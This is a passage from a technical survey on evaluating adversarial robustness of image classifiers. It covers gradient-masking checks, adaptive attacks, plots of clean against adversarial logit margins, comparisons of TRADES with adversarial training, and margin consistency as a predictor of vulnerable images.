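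The main signal has the name First-Order Stationarity Condition, or FOSC, which suggests a measure of whether an attack has converged. The formula contains no attack. It is the average length of the loss gradient at the test images,

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\|\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\|_2,$$

and a value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. Large gradients can accompany masking, as in networks whose loss spikes near each image. But the rescaled cat network, with a gradient of exactly zero, gets a perfect score. The formula cannot detect vanishing gradients, and it points the wrong way for them.

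Talluri tested the signal on ten robust models from RobustBench. It flagged two, with values of 0.11 and 0.14, and these had the lowest robust accuracy of the ten (60.27% and 43.21%). Gomes also studied the model with 43.21% accuracy, which is from Wong and colleagues. It passed the sanity checks, with accuracy of 55% under FGSM, 49.5% under PGD, 60% under SPSA and zero when the perturbation size was unlimited, and Gomes saw no sign of masking. These results suggest that the signal picks out less robust models, whose gradients tend to be larger.

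An undefended network might well exceed the threshold too, but Talluri did not include one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that robust classifiers have gradients more tightly concentrated around zero than ordinary classifiers do. That comparison may use gradients scaled to equal length, so it is only suggestive. The loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence, so two images that are equally easy to attack can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose that an ℓ2 change of 0.25 is just enough to make a two-class network misclassify either image, and that the logit margin falls linearly. If the first image has a margin of 10, the slope is 40, and the loss gradient is that slope times the probability of the wrong class, or about 0.002. If the second has a margin of 2, the slope is 8 and the loss gradient is about 0.95.

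Talluri describes the full screen in two ways. In the definitions, a positive result requires any two of three signals: FOSC, a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. The experiment that removes components one at a time replaces noise sensitivity with a measure of how well the classes separate in the network's features. The combined screen detected 92% of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, compared with 75% for FOSC alone. None of the 12 was a sound model, so this test can't measure the false-alarm rate. Talluri also chose the FOSC threshold to reach that detection rate, tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard that supplied the ten models, and warns that other data may need different thresholds.

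### Why passing every check is not enough

Feature Scatter showed that a network can pass the usual comparisons between attacks and still lose 28.5 points to a better one. This can happen because two attacks can miss the same adversarial examples. PGD and SPSA obtain the gradient of the loss differently, but both use it to increase the loss, so a loss surface that causes one to fail may cause the other to fail too. Planted adversarial examples avoid this problem, but the tester chooses where to put them and gives the network a new last layer, so an attack that finds them may still miss the original network's adversarial examples.

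The people who designed these checks say that passing them does not prove an evaluation is sound. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that none are left.

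These checks cannot replace an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying how a particular defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of an evaluation, and it is also the part that is hard to automate. Other researchers wrote adaptive attacks against thirteen defences published after Carlini and colleagues' guidelines, and found each defence less robust than reported. A re-evaluation of a later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", reached the same conclusion.

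## Plotting clean margins against adversarial margins

Robust accuracy reflects only whether the model still classifies each image correctly under attack. The logits saved during the attack also give a clean margin and an adversarial margin for every image. A scatter plot of the two margins shows how many images the attack caused the model to misclassify and how much margin the other images lost.

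### Drawing and reading the plot

1. Attack every test image at one fixed radius, with the same steps and restarts.
2. Compute the clean margin $M(x)$ and the adversarial margin $M(x^*)$, both for the true class.
3. Plot each image as a point, with $M(x)$ on the horizontal axis and $M(x^*)$ on the vertical axis, using the same scale for both.
4. Draw the two zero lines and the diagonal $M(x^*)=M(x)$.

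*Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also colours each point by the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions and adds a histogram along each axis.

The fixed radius matters because some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label and stop just past the decision boundary. Their adversarial margins are therefore close to zero, as Ngnawé and colleagues found on robust networks. Stopping rules can also affect the margins. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) run a second attack only on images that survive the first. This saves time and gives the right accuracy, but on a margin plot, the images broken by the first attack would have had a weaker search than those broken by the second.

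The zero lines separate correct predictions from incorrect ones and divide the plot into four regions.

| Region | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Share of images in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | Correct | Correct | Robust accuracy under this attack |
| Lower right | Correct | Wrong | Boundary error |
| Lower left | Wrong | Wrong | Natural error |
| Upper left | Wrong | Correct | Should be zero |

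The diagonal has a meaning because the threat set includes the unaltered image. Let $M_{\min}(x)$ be the lowest margin anywhere in the threat set. Then

$$M_{\min}(x)\le M(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{\min}(x)\le M(x^*).$$

The first inequality places the true worst case on or below the diagonal. By the second, the true worst case is never higher than the plotted point, so a better attack can only move points down. The vertical distance from the diagonal to a point, $M(x)-M(x^*)$, is the margin that the image lost. (Some researchers plot this loss directly.)

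If a Lipschitz bound on the network limits the change in margin to at most $L$ per unit of distance, no point can lie more than $L\varepsilon$ below the diagonal. An image with a positive clean margin therefore cannot have an adversarial margin below $-L\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this fact to detect attacks, since a successful adversarial example must have a margin close to zero. Clean images near the boundary also have small margins, so such a detector works best when the network gives most clean images large margins.

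### Three images

Suppose an attack on three correctly classified images gives these logit margins:

| Image | Clean margin | Adversarial margin | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A and C are in the upper right and B is in the lower right, so robust accuracy is two in three. A and B have the same clean margin, so no one could have predicted from the clean margin alone which of them would be misclassified under attack. The average adversarial margin is −0.07 even though the attack failed on most of the images, so an average can misrepresent the individual points.

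C is the hardest to interpret. It lies almost on the diagonal, either because the network is very flat around it or because the attack hardly moved. The losses recorded at each step may show that the attack was stuck. If they don't, and several attacks with different loss functions and starting points all end with a margin near 0.3, flatness is more likely, though still unproven. C's margin is also small, so an attack with a slightly larger radius might succeed.

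### Points above the diagonal

A point above the diagonal means the attack returned an image with a larger margin than the original. Leaving the image unchanged would have given a lower margin, so the attack is faulty, at least as a search for low margins.

A few points may lie slightly above the diagonal even when the attack is working correctly. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on every class, whereas the logit margin depends only on the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose an attack changes the earlier cat image's logits from 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog to 3, 0.9 and 0.9. The cross-entropy rises from 0.170 to 0.219, but the logit margin also rises, from 2.0 to 2.1. The probability margin falls from 0.730 to 0.705, so the image is above the diagonal on a plot of logit margins and below it on a plot of probability margins. A large group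 of points above the diagonal, or any point far above it, suggests a real error such as a reversed sign or a wrong label.

Attacking the margin directly avoids the mismatch. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% when the attack maximized the cross-entropy and 50.42% when it minimized the logit margin. On average, a plot made with the cross-entropy version would put more than 4% of images on the wrong side of the zero line.

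Another remedy is to keep the lowest-margin image that the attack visited, counting the original image as a candidate. No point on the plot can then lie above the diagonal. This gives the tightest estimate of each adversarial margin, but it hides failures, because an attack that moved in the wrong direction now produces points on the diagonal instead of above it. Plotting the attack's raw output as well keeps these failures visible.

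The upper-left region should be empty, and Kim and colleagues found no points there. Points appear there when the attack doesn't use the true label, as in the evaluation described earlier that attacked the predicted label instead. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a large-scale case on CIFAR-100. The attack inside TRADES increases the divergence between two predictions without using the label. In some epochs of an unstable training run, accuracy was higher on the attacked training images than on the clean ones. The attack must therefore have corrected more predictions than it broke, so the upper-left region would have held more points than the lower-right one.

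### Logits or probabilities

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a logit margin and a probability margin have the same sign. Choosing one over the other changes the shape of the point cloud but not the number of points in each region.

Probability margins are easier to compare than logit margins because they lie between −1 and 1, but they squeeze confident predictions together. With two classes, logit margins of 10 and 5 become probability margins of 0.9999 and 0.987, so an image whose logit margin fell from 10 to 5 would look almost unchanged on a plot of probability margins.

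In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted histograms of the margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images, using both logits and probabilities. For an adversarially trained network, the logit margins had two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images close to the boundary. These two groups were much harder to see in the probability histogram, because most correctly classified images had margins near 1. Kanai and colleagues therefore recommend logits for studying a trained network.

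### Multiplying every logit by ten

Logit margins have a drawback of their own, the dependence on scale described earlier. Suppose someone multiplies all the logits of the network in the three-image example by ten and keeps the same attacked images. If the network has two classes, the margins change as follows:

| Image | Logit margins before | Logit margins after | Probability margins before | Probability margins after |
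|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 → 0.5 | 30 → 5 | 0.905 → 0.245 | 1.000 → 0.987 |
| B | 3.0 → −1.0 | 30 → −10 | 0.905 → −0.462 | 1.000 → −1.000 |
| C | 0.4 → 0.3 | 4 → 3 | 0.197 → 0.149 | 0.964 → 0.905 |

Multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change which one is highest, so the predicted labels are the same and robust accuracy on these images is still two in three. On the logit plot, every point is now ten times as far from the origin. The change in the probability plot is more misleading, because image A used to lose most of its margin and now seems to lose almost none. Someone comparing the two probability plots might well conclude that the second network was smoother.

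The scale of the logits can also change which adversarial images an attack finds, and no single scale is best for attacking every network. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images that PGD breaks in few steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack only. This cut the GAIRAT network's accuracy under twenty-step PGD from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on a network with ordinary adversarial training, raising its accuracy from the published 46.73% to 52.61%.

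The ratio of an image's adversarial margin to its clean margin does not depend on the scale. For image A, it is 1/6 in both versions of the network. Neither does Croce and Hein's measure, which divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, depend on the scale. For the cat image used earlier, this measure is 2/3 before the attack and −1/4 after it.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) divides the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. The resulting margin is a distance in the space of features that feed that layer, and rescaling the last layer alone doesn't affect it. However, the margin still depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying the features by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten leaves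 the logits unchanged but increases the normalised margin tenfold.

The scale problem matters most when a plot compares different networks. Within a single network, the logit margins share one scale, so the relative positions of the points are meaningful.

### Choosing the rival class

The usual margin is the true-class logit minus the largest wrong-class logit, so the rival class can change after an attack. A fixed-rival margin keeps the strongest wrong class from the clean image. Suppose dog is the closest rival for the clean cat image, and the attack produces logits of 1.5 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 2.0 for frog. The usual margin is −0.5, which correctly shows that the network now classifies the image as a frog. The fixed-rival margin is +0.5, so a plot that uses it would wrongly count the image as surviving the attack.

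A margin measured against a fixed rival can miss a successful attack in this way, but it cannot show a success where there was none, because the strongest wrong class scores at least as high as any particular wrong class. A fixed rival suits an attack aimed at a chosen target because the margin compares the same two classes throughout. For a plot of overall robustness, the re-selected rival is better.

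Some evidence suggests that the highest-scoring wrong class on the clean image is a poor guide to the class that an attack will reach. Seguin and colleagues ranked the wrong classes by their average logit for each true class. Ordinary networks often misclassified images as the class that ranked second, while adversarially trained networks spread their errors over a slightly broader set. Kanai and colleagues found that the loss changes less steeply when an attack targets the highest-scoring wrong class than when it targets a random wrong class, so a class with a lower score may be easier to reach. A thorough attack therefore targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the lowest margin.

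Other researchers replace the maximum over rivals with a smooth version that takes all of them into account. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe one that a training method called DyART uses:

$$M_\beta(x)=z_y-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{i\ne y}e^{\beta z_i}.$$

$M_\beta$ approaches the ordinary margin as $\beta$ increases. It never exceeds the ordinary margin, but with $K$ classes it can be lower by up to $\ln(K-1)/\beta$. With ten classes and $\beta=1$, the difference can reach 2.2 logits, so some correctly classified images would fall below the zero line. However, $M_1$ is the log-odds of the true class, so the cross-entropy rises exactly when $M_1$ falls. A point above the diagonal on a plot of $M_1$ therefore means that the attack failed to raise the cross-entropy.

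### Images that the network already misclassifies

Including every test image keeps the plot consistent with robust accuracy, which counts natural errors as failures. The shares in the four regions then show how the total error divides into natural and boundary error. Leaving out images misclassified before the attack makes sense for measuring how much margin the attack removes from correct predictions. The caption then needs a note about the exclusion, because the share in the upper-right region is no longer robust accuracy. If 80 of 100 images are correct before an attack and 40 of those remain correct after it, the upper-right region holds 40% of all the images but 50% of those plotted.

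Many evaluations don't attack images that the model already misclassifies. If the plot still includes these images, they lie exactly on the diagonal in the lower left and look like images on which the attack got stuck.

A margin computed from the predicted class instead of the true one is never negative, so its sign doesn't show whether an image is misclassified. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) includes histograms of such margins. Unlabelled images require using the predicted class, but on a clean-against-adversarial plot this would move the points from all four regions into the upper right.

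### Similar robustness, different margins

Kim and colleagues used margin plots to compare adversarial training with TRADES. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using ten-step PGD for training and fifty-step PGD for testing. The two networks had similar robust accuracy, 53.94% with adversarial training and 52.98% with TRADES.

The two networks' histograms were very different on the 10,000 attacked test images. The adversarially trained network was more confident, with many probability margins close to 1, while the TRADES network had only a few there and a lower average. The TRADES network was smoother, since the KL divergence between its clean and attacked predictions was lower, which means that its predictions changed less.

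The scatter plot shows how two such different networks can reach similar totals. Kim and colleagues report a boundary error of 31.6% for adversarial training and a natural error of 17.8% for TRADES. Together with the robust accuracies, and assuming that all the figures describe the same two networks, these give:

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
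| Adversarial training | 14.5% | 31.6% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 17.8% | 29.2% | 53.0% |

TRADES got more images wrong from the start and lost fewer to the attack.

The two methods' robust accuracies differ more under other conditions. When Kim and colleagues trained three networks per method with a faster schedule, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.87% for adversarial training and 48.90% for TRADES. With a stepwise schedule and no early stopping, TRADES led, 50.05% to 44.61%. The difference in margins and divergence was more stable, reappearing with other random starts and training settings. At a perturbation bound of 16/255, this difference could be much larger.

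On MNIST, however, the average margins at a radius of 0.35 were close, at 0.948 for adversarial training and 0.939 for TRADES. Both networks were so accurate that most probability margins were near the maximum, leaving little room for a difference.

### Why a divergence penalty holds the margin down

Kim and colleagues trace the difference to the second term of the TRADES loss, the penalty on the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. Their argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Let $p$ be the probability of the true class on the clean image and $p^*$ its probability on the attacked image. The clean probability margin is $2p-1$, so it rises and falls with $p$. The divergence is

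$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{p^*}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*},$$

and its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial p}=\ln\frac{p}{p^*}-\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}.$$

An attack normally makes $p^*$ smaller than $p$, so this slope is positive. For example, it is 1.79 when $p=0.9$ and $p^*=0.6$. Training lowers the divergence, so this part of the gradient pushes $p$ down and shrinks the clean margin.

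The same reasoning works with more classes, where the push on each class is proportional to $\ln(p_i/p_i^*)$. In the original cat example, with attacked logits of 1.5, 2.0 and 0, the logarithm is 0.89 for cat and −1.61 for dog, so the penalty pushes the clean probability of "cat" down and "dog" up. Kim and colleagues checked the signs on a TRADES network and found the same pattern on every test image. The values were further from zero at a radius of 16/255 than at 8/255, so Kim and colleagues expect the effect to grow with the radius.

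The derivation leaves out the gradient through $p^*$. Lowering the divergence also pushes $p^*$ up, and because both probabilities come from the same weights, an update that raises one may raise the other. If an update raises both by the same small amount $\delta$, then with $p=0.9$ and $p^*=0.6$ the divergence grows by about $0.54\delta$, so the penalty opposes the update, as Kim and colleagues argue. But with $p^*=0.1$ the divergence shrinks by about $4.49\delta$, so the penalty favours an update that increases the margin. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a real network.

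Their measurements are therefore the more important evidence. At the end of each epoch, they computed the full gradient of each TRADES term and compared it with the direction that increases the clean margin. Training on the cross-entropy term raised the clean margin, and training on the divergence term lowered it.

A result from distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's predictions, also supports this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that when a network learns to match a fixed prediction, the best logit margin is finite. If the target gives 0.90 to cat and 0.05 to dog, the best margin between them is $\ln 18$, or 2.89. With cross-entropy against a true label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best. In TRADES, the target is the network's own clean prediction, which the cross-entropy term keeps making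 more confident, so the result applies only by analogy.

### Bridged adversarial training

Kim and colleagues designed bridged adversarial training to weaken this effect. The method also computes the model's prediction at the midpoint between the clean and attacked images, and penalises two smaller divergences, from clean to midpoint and from midpoint to attacked. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, if the midpoint probability is 0.75, the downward push on the clean probability falls from 1.79 to 1.10.

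Bridged training reached 52.41% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.87% for adversarial training and 48.90% for TRADES. On the scatter plot, its margins were near 1 more often than TRADES margins were, and its boundary error was 28.8%, lower than adversarial training's.

Part of the gain over TRADES comes from the attack the bridged method used during training, which raised the cross-entropy instead of the divergence. With the divergence attack, the method scored 51.37% in a single run, so the midpoint may account for about 2.5 of the 3.5 points. Simply mixing the losses of adversarial training and TRADES reached 52.17% at the best of three settings. These results suggest that balancing margin against smoothness helps, but they do not show that a midpoint is the only good way to do it.

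### Other published margin plots

Histograms of one margin are much more common than scatter plots of two. Seguin and colleagues plotted the gap between the top two logits for an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, both on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had large gaps and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The adversarially trained network's gaps peaked at zero and rarely exceeded five, but its robust accuracy was 41.5%. On a scatter plot with clean margin on the horizontal axis and adversarial margin on the vertical, the ordinary network's points would lie far to the right and entirely below zero, while the adversarially trained network's points would start further left and some would stay above zero. Within the adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps were still classified correctly under attack more often, but ranking the two networks by average clean margin would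 have put the less robust one first.

Kanai and colleagues plotted adversarial margins to find out why several variants of adversarial training did well under PGD but badly under AutoAttack. The variants in the table below mostly give extra weight or special treatment to difficult images. SOVR, Kanai and colleagues' proposed method, uses a stronger loss for images with small margins. The table reports margins averaged over attacked CIFAR-10 training images at the end of training, and accuracies on test images with early stopping.

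| Training method | Average logit margin | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOVR | 4.34 | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6% | 37.2% |

GAIRAT scored best under PGD by seven points, but its margins were clustered just above zero, and a stronger attack made it misclassify many more images. Kanai and colleagues attribute the PGD result to small loss gradients. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods they compared, so PGD had little signal to follow even though the logit margins were small.

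The histogram was a useful warning in this case, but average margins do not reliably rank models by robustness. EWAT had a smaller average margin than MART but did better under AutoAttack. A wider network with ordinary adversarial training had an average margin of 6.96, nearly twice that of the ResNet-18, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 3.9 points higher. The scale of the logits may explain part of that difference.

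In an older example, a training method increased margins without much real benefit. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) plots margins for MNIST networks trained with and without a penalty based on the entropy of their predictions. The penalty increased the margins and helped against white-box attacks, but it didn't help significantly against black-box attacks.

### Failures that the plot cannot show

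A plot can look healthy because the attack failed in an unremarkable way. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using the same settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

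The unstable network was about half as robust as the other, but it would look better on a margin plot made with PGD because more of its points would be in the upper right. The gradient-free Square Attack fooled the unstable network on far more images than PGD did, a clear sign of gradient masking. Seven of ten training runs at these settings had this problem, but none of ten did when Li and colleagues raised the weight on the divergence penalty from 3 to 6.

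Fifty-step PGD similarly overestimated the robustness of the networks that Kim and colleagues trained at 16/255. TRADES had 24.52% accuracy under PGD but 14.63% under AutoAttack, and adversarial training had 29.01% and 24.24%. In a PGD plot, about 10% of the TRADES images would therefore have positive margins even though AutoAttack can make the network misclassify them. Plotting a second attack in another colour is an easy precaution, because any image whose margin drops sharply under the second attack reveals a weakness in the first.

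Even with a perfect attack, the plot doesn't show which wrong class the network predicted, so a network whose errors under attack are all "frog" can have the same plot as one whose errors are spread over nine classes. It also doesn't show whether the attack changed what the picture depicts, in which case the new label may be reasonable. The plot covers only one radius, and two networks with identical plots at 8/255 may differ greatly at 12/255.

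Finally, neither axis measures distance between images. Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. During training, the distance from the boundary to the closest image grew, but the average distance fell sharply. The classifier separated the training images perfectly, and on such data the cross-entropy approaches zero only if the logit margins keep growing. A plot of clean logit margins would have shown them growing steadily while most images were getting closer to the boundary.

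## Predicting weakness from margins

Wu and Yu's comparison followed one network through training. Within a single trained network, a small clean margin may still identify the images that are easiest to attack. If so, one run of the network could replace a compute-intensive search. Researchers have also tried to predict which models will lose their measured robustness when an attack runs for longer. Clean margins rank images fairly well in most adversarially trained networks, but predicting whether a whole model will lose its measured robustness requires more of the attack record.

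### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins put images in the same order as their input margins. For any two images,

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_1)\le d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_2)\iff d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_1)\le d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_2),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the gap between the two highest logits. Neither quantity needs the true label. The condition concerns only the order of the images, so multiplying every logit by ten doesn't affect it.

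Their main theorem is that this property is exactly what makes the logit margin a perfect detector of vulnerable images. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every radius $\varepsilon$ there is a cut-off $t$ such that the vulnerable images are precisely those with a logit margin of $t$ or less. Conversely, if such a cut-off exists for every radius, the network is margin-consistent (leaving aside images with exactly equal input margins). Three invented images show how the proof works:

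| Image | Input margin | Logit margin, consistent network | Logit margin, inconsistent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3/255 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 6/255 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| F | 11/255 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

At a radius of 8/255, D and E are vulnerable and F is not. In the consistent network, E is the vulnerable image furthest from the boundary, so its logit margin of 1.5 can serve as the cut-off. Images closer to the boundary than E have smaller logit margins and images further away have larger ones, so this cut-off separates the vulnerable images from the rest without error. In the inconsistent network, any cut-off high enough to flag E also flags F. Whenever logit margins rank two images in the wrong order, no cut-off can separate them at a radius between their input margins.

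Real networks are at best approximately consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The inconsistent network above has two pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so $\tau=1/3$. A value of 0.75 means that the two margins put 87.5% of pairs in the same order.

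### Tests on 32 robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated input margins by running FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-distance attack, on all 10,000 test images with no limit on distance, which gives upper bounds on the true margins. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the totals are about right at that radius, but it doesn't test whether the estimates rank the images correctly by margin.

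The correlations reached 0.86 and were at least 0.68 for 30 of the 32 networks. The table below shows some of the results at a radius of 8/255. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a random vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so guessing scores 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of robust images flagged by a cut-off that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

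| Training method | Kendall's τ | Detection score | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper-based adversarial training (CIFAR-100) | 0.85 | 0.98 | 12% | 28.88% |
| TRADES, wide network | 0.75 | 0.96 | 25% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 23% | 36.91% |
| DyART | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% | 63.89% |
| MMA | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% | 41.44% |

For the TRADES network, the cut-off would flag a quarter of the robust images and nearly all the vulnerable ones. That is good enough to choose which images to test with a full attack, but not to declare any single image safe. For the two weak networks, the cut-off is nearly useless because it flags most of the test set.

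Both networks with weak correlations were trained with methods that try to enlarge input margins directly. The training method can't be the whole explanation, since the MMA network trained for ℓ2 robustness had a correlation of 0.66. Robust accuracy doesn't predict the correlation either. The DyART network had a weak correlation despite being the most robust in the table, while a CIFAR-100 network with only 18.95% robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.83.

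The last layer doesn't seem to cause the mismatch. Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in the feature space that feeds the last layer, and the two weak correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly in the earlier layers. They hypothesize that a network is margin-consistent when these layers preserve distances to the boundary, up to a common scale factor.

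The weak networks' features still contained useful information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 training images to take these features and predict the FAB distance. Its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART. False alarms fell to 51% for MMA and 33% for DyART.

The result extends beyond these datasets and this norm. Correlations were 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, and 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images.

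Each network needs its own cut-off because logit scales differ. Catching 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 required a cut-off of 11.04 logits for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 2.87 for the wide TRADES network. Using the clean margin therefore requires first attacking a sample of images to set the cut-off.

Ngnawé and colleagues also used such a sample to estimate robust accuracy. They attacked a few hundred random images, chose the cut-off that best reproduced the robust accuracy on those images, and then counted the correctly classified images above the cut-off in the full test set. With 300 images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks, but not for the two weak ones. The benefit may be smaller than it seems, because for a network with 53% robust accuracy, reporting the result on 300 random images would itself be off by only about 2.3 points on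 average.

A small logit margin doesn't mean that the prediction is wrong, since an image near the decision boundary may be on either side of it. FAB's adversarial examples fell below the cut-offs because FAB stops just past the boundary. An attack that continues further can produce a wrong prediction with a large margin, so a large margin doesn't rule out tampering.

### Why a Lipschitz bound does not fix the order

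A Lipschitz bound might seem to guarantee margin consistency, but it works in only one direction. If the logit margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then it must fall to zero somewhere within the input margin, and so

$$d_{\mathrm{out}}(x)\le L\,d_{\mathrm{in}}(x).$$

A large logit margin therefore implies a large distance to the boundary, but a small margin does not imply a small distance. Suppose the margin can change by at most one logit per pixel level. Image G is 4 levels from the boundary with a logit margin of 3, and image H is 10 levels away with a margin of 2. Both satisfy the bound, but G is easier to attack despite its larger margin, because its margin falls by an average of 0.75 logits per level on the way to the boundary, compared with 0.2 for H.

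*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a similar one-sided result for any change to an image, with no assumption about the classifier. If a change flips the label, the clean logit margin was at most $\sqrt2$ times the Euclidean length of the resulting change in the logits. The converse doesn't hold, so an image with a margin below that limit may still keep its label.

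Ranking images by their distance to the decision boundary requires both the margin and the local steepness. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a safe radius that depends on the margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant. The margin alone gives the right order if the steepness is about the same for every image. The high correlations on robust networks suggest that adversarial training often makes the steepness similar across images, although its objective doesn't require this.

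### Neural collapse and a pathology study

Ngnawé and colleagues worried that very long training could destroy margin consistency. When training continues long after a network has fitted every training image, the features of each class tend to converge towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If all cat images had identical features, they would also have identical logit margins, even if their distances from the decision boundary differed.

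Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, looked for neural collapse in robust networks. They trained for 400 epochs, until the networks classified every training image correctly both with and without an attack. Adversarial training produced neural collapse on both the clean and the attacked training images. With TRADES, the features stayed about ten times more spread out by their measures. Neural collapse did not carry over to test images, which were further from it under robust training than under ordinary training.

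These results make the worry less pressing, because margin consistency is a claim about new images. Ngnawé and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks themselves, one with adversarial training and one with TRADES, and found almost the same correlation in both (0.75 and 0.74). However, they left the effect of training all the way to collapse for future work.

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to microscope slides of lung cancer in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. They trained networks to distinguish five tumour subtypes on 143 slides, giving extra weight to slides with small logit margins. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they present as support for margin consistency.

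These correlations compare the logit margin with the margin in feature space (the logit gap divided by the distance between two classes' weight vectors), not with the input margin. If those distances were all equal, the correlation would be 1 for any network, even one with no resistance to attack. Sabouri Rad and colleagues report no input margins estimated by an attack, so their study does not show whether small logit margins identify the slides that are easiest to attack.

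### Margin-drop coordinates

Even perfect margin consistency does not reveal whether an attack was too short. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the record of a short attack can show which models would do much worse under a longer one, with the radius fixed and only the attack effort changed. In their experiments, going from 10 to 200 steps of PGD raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, so running the long attack only on those models could save substantial computation.

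Their method splits the margin lost by each image into parts. Take a correctly classified image, let $M$ be its clean margin over the closest rival class, and keep that rival fixed. Let $g$ be the gradient of this margin with respect to the pixels. If the margin changed in a straight line, the largest drop that an attack could cause within the radius $\varepsilon$ would be

$$s=\varepsilon\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

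The norm $\|g\|_q$ is the length of the gradient for an ℓ2 threat set and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an ℓ∞ threat set.

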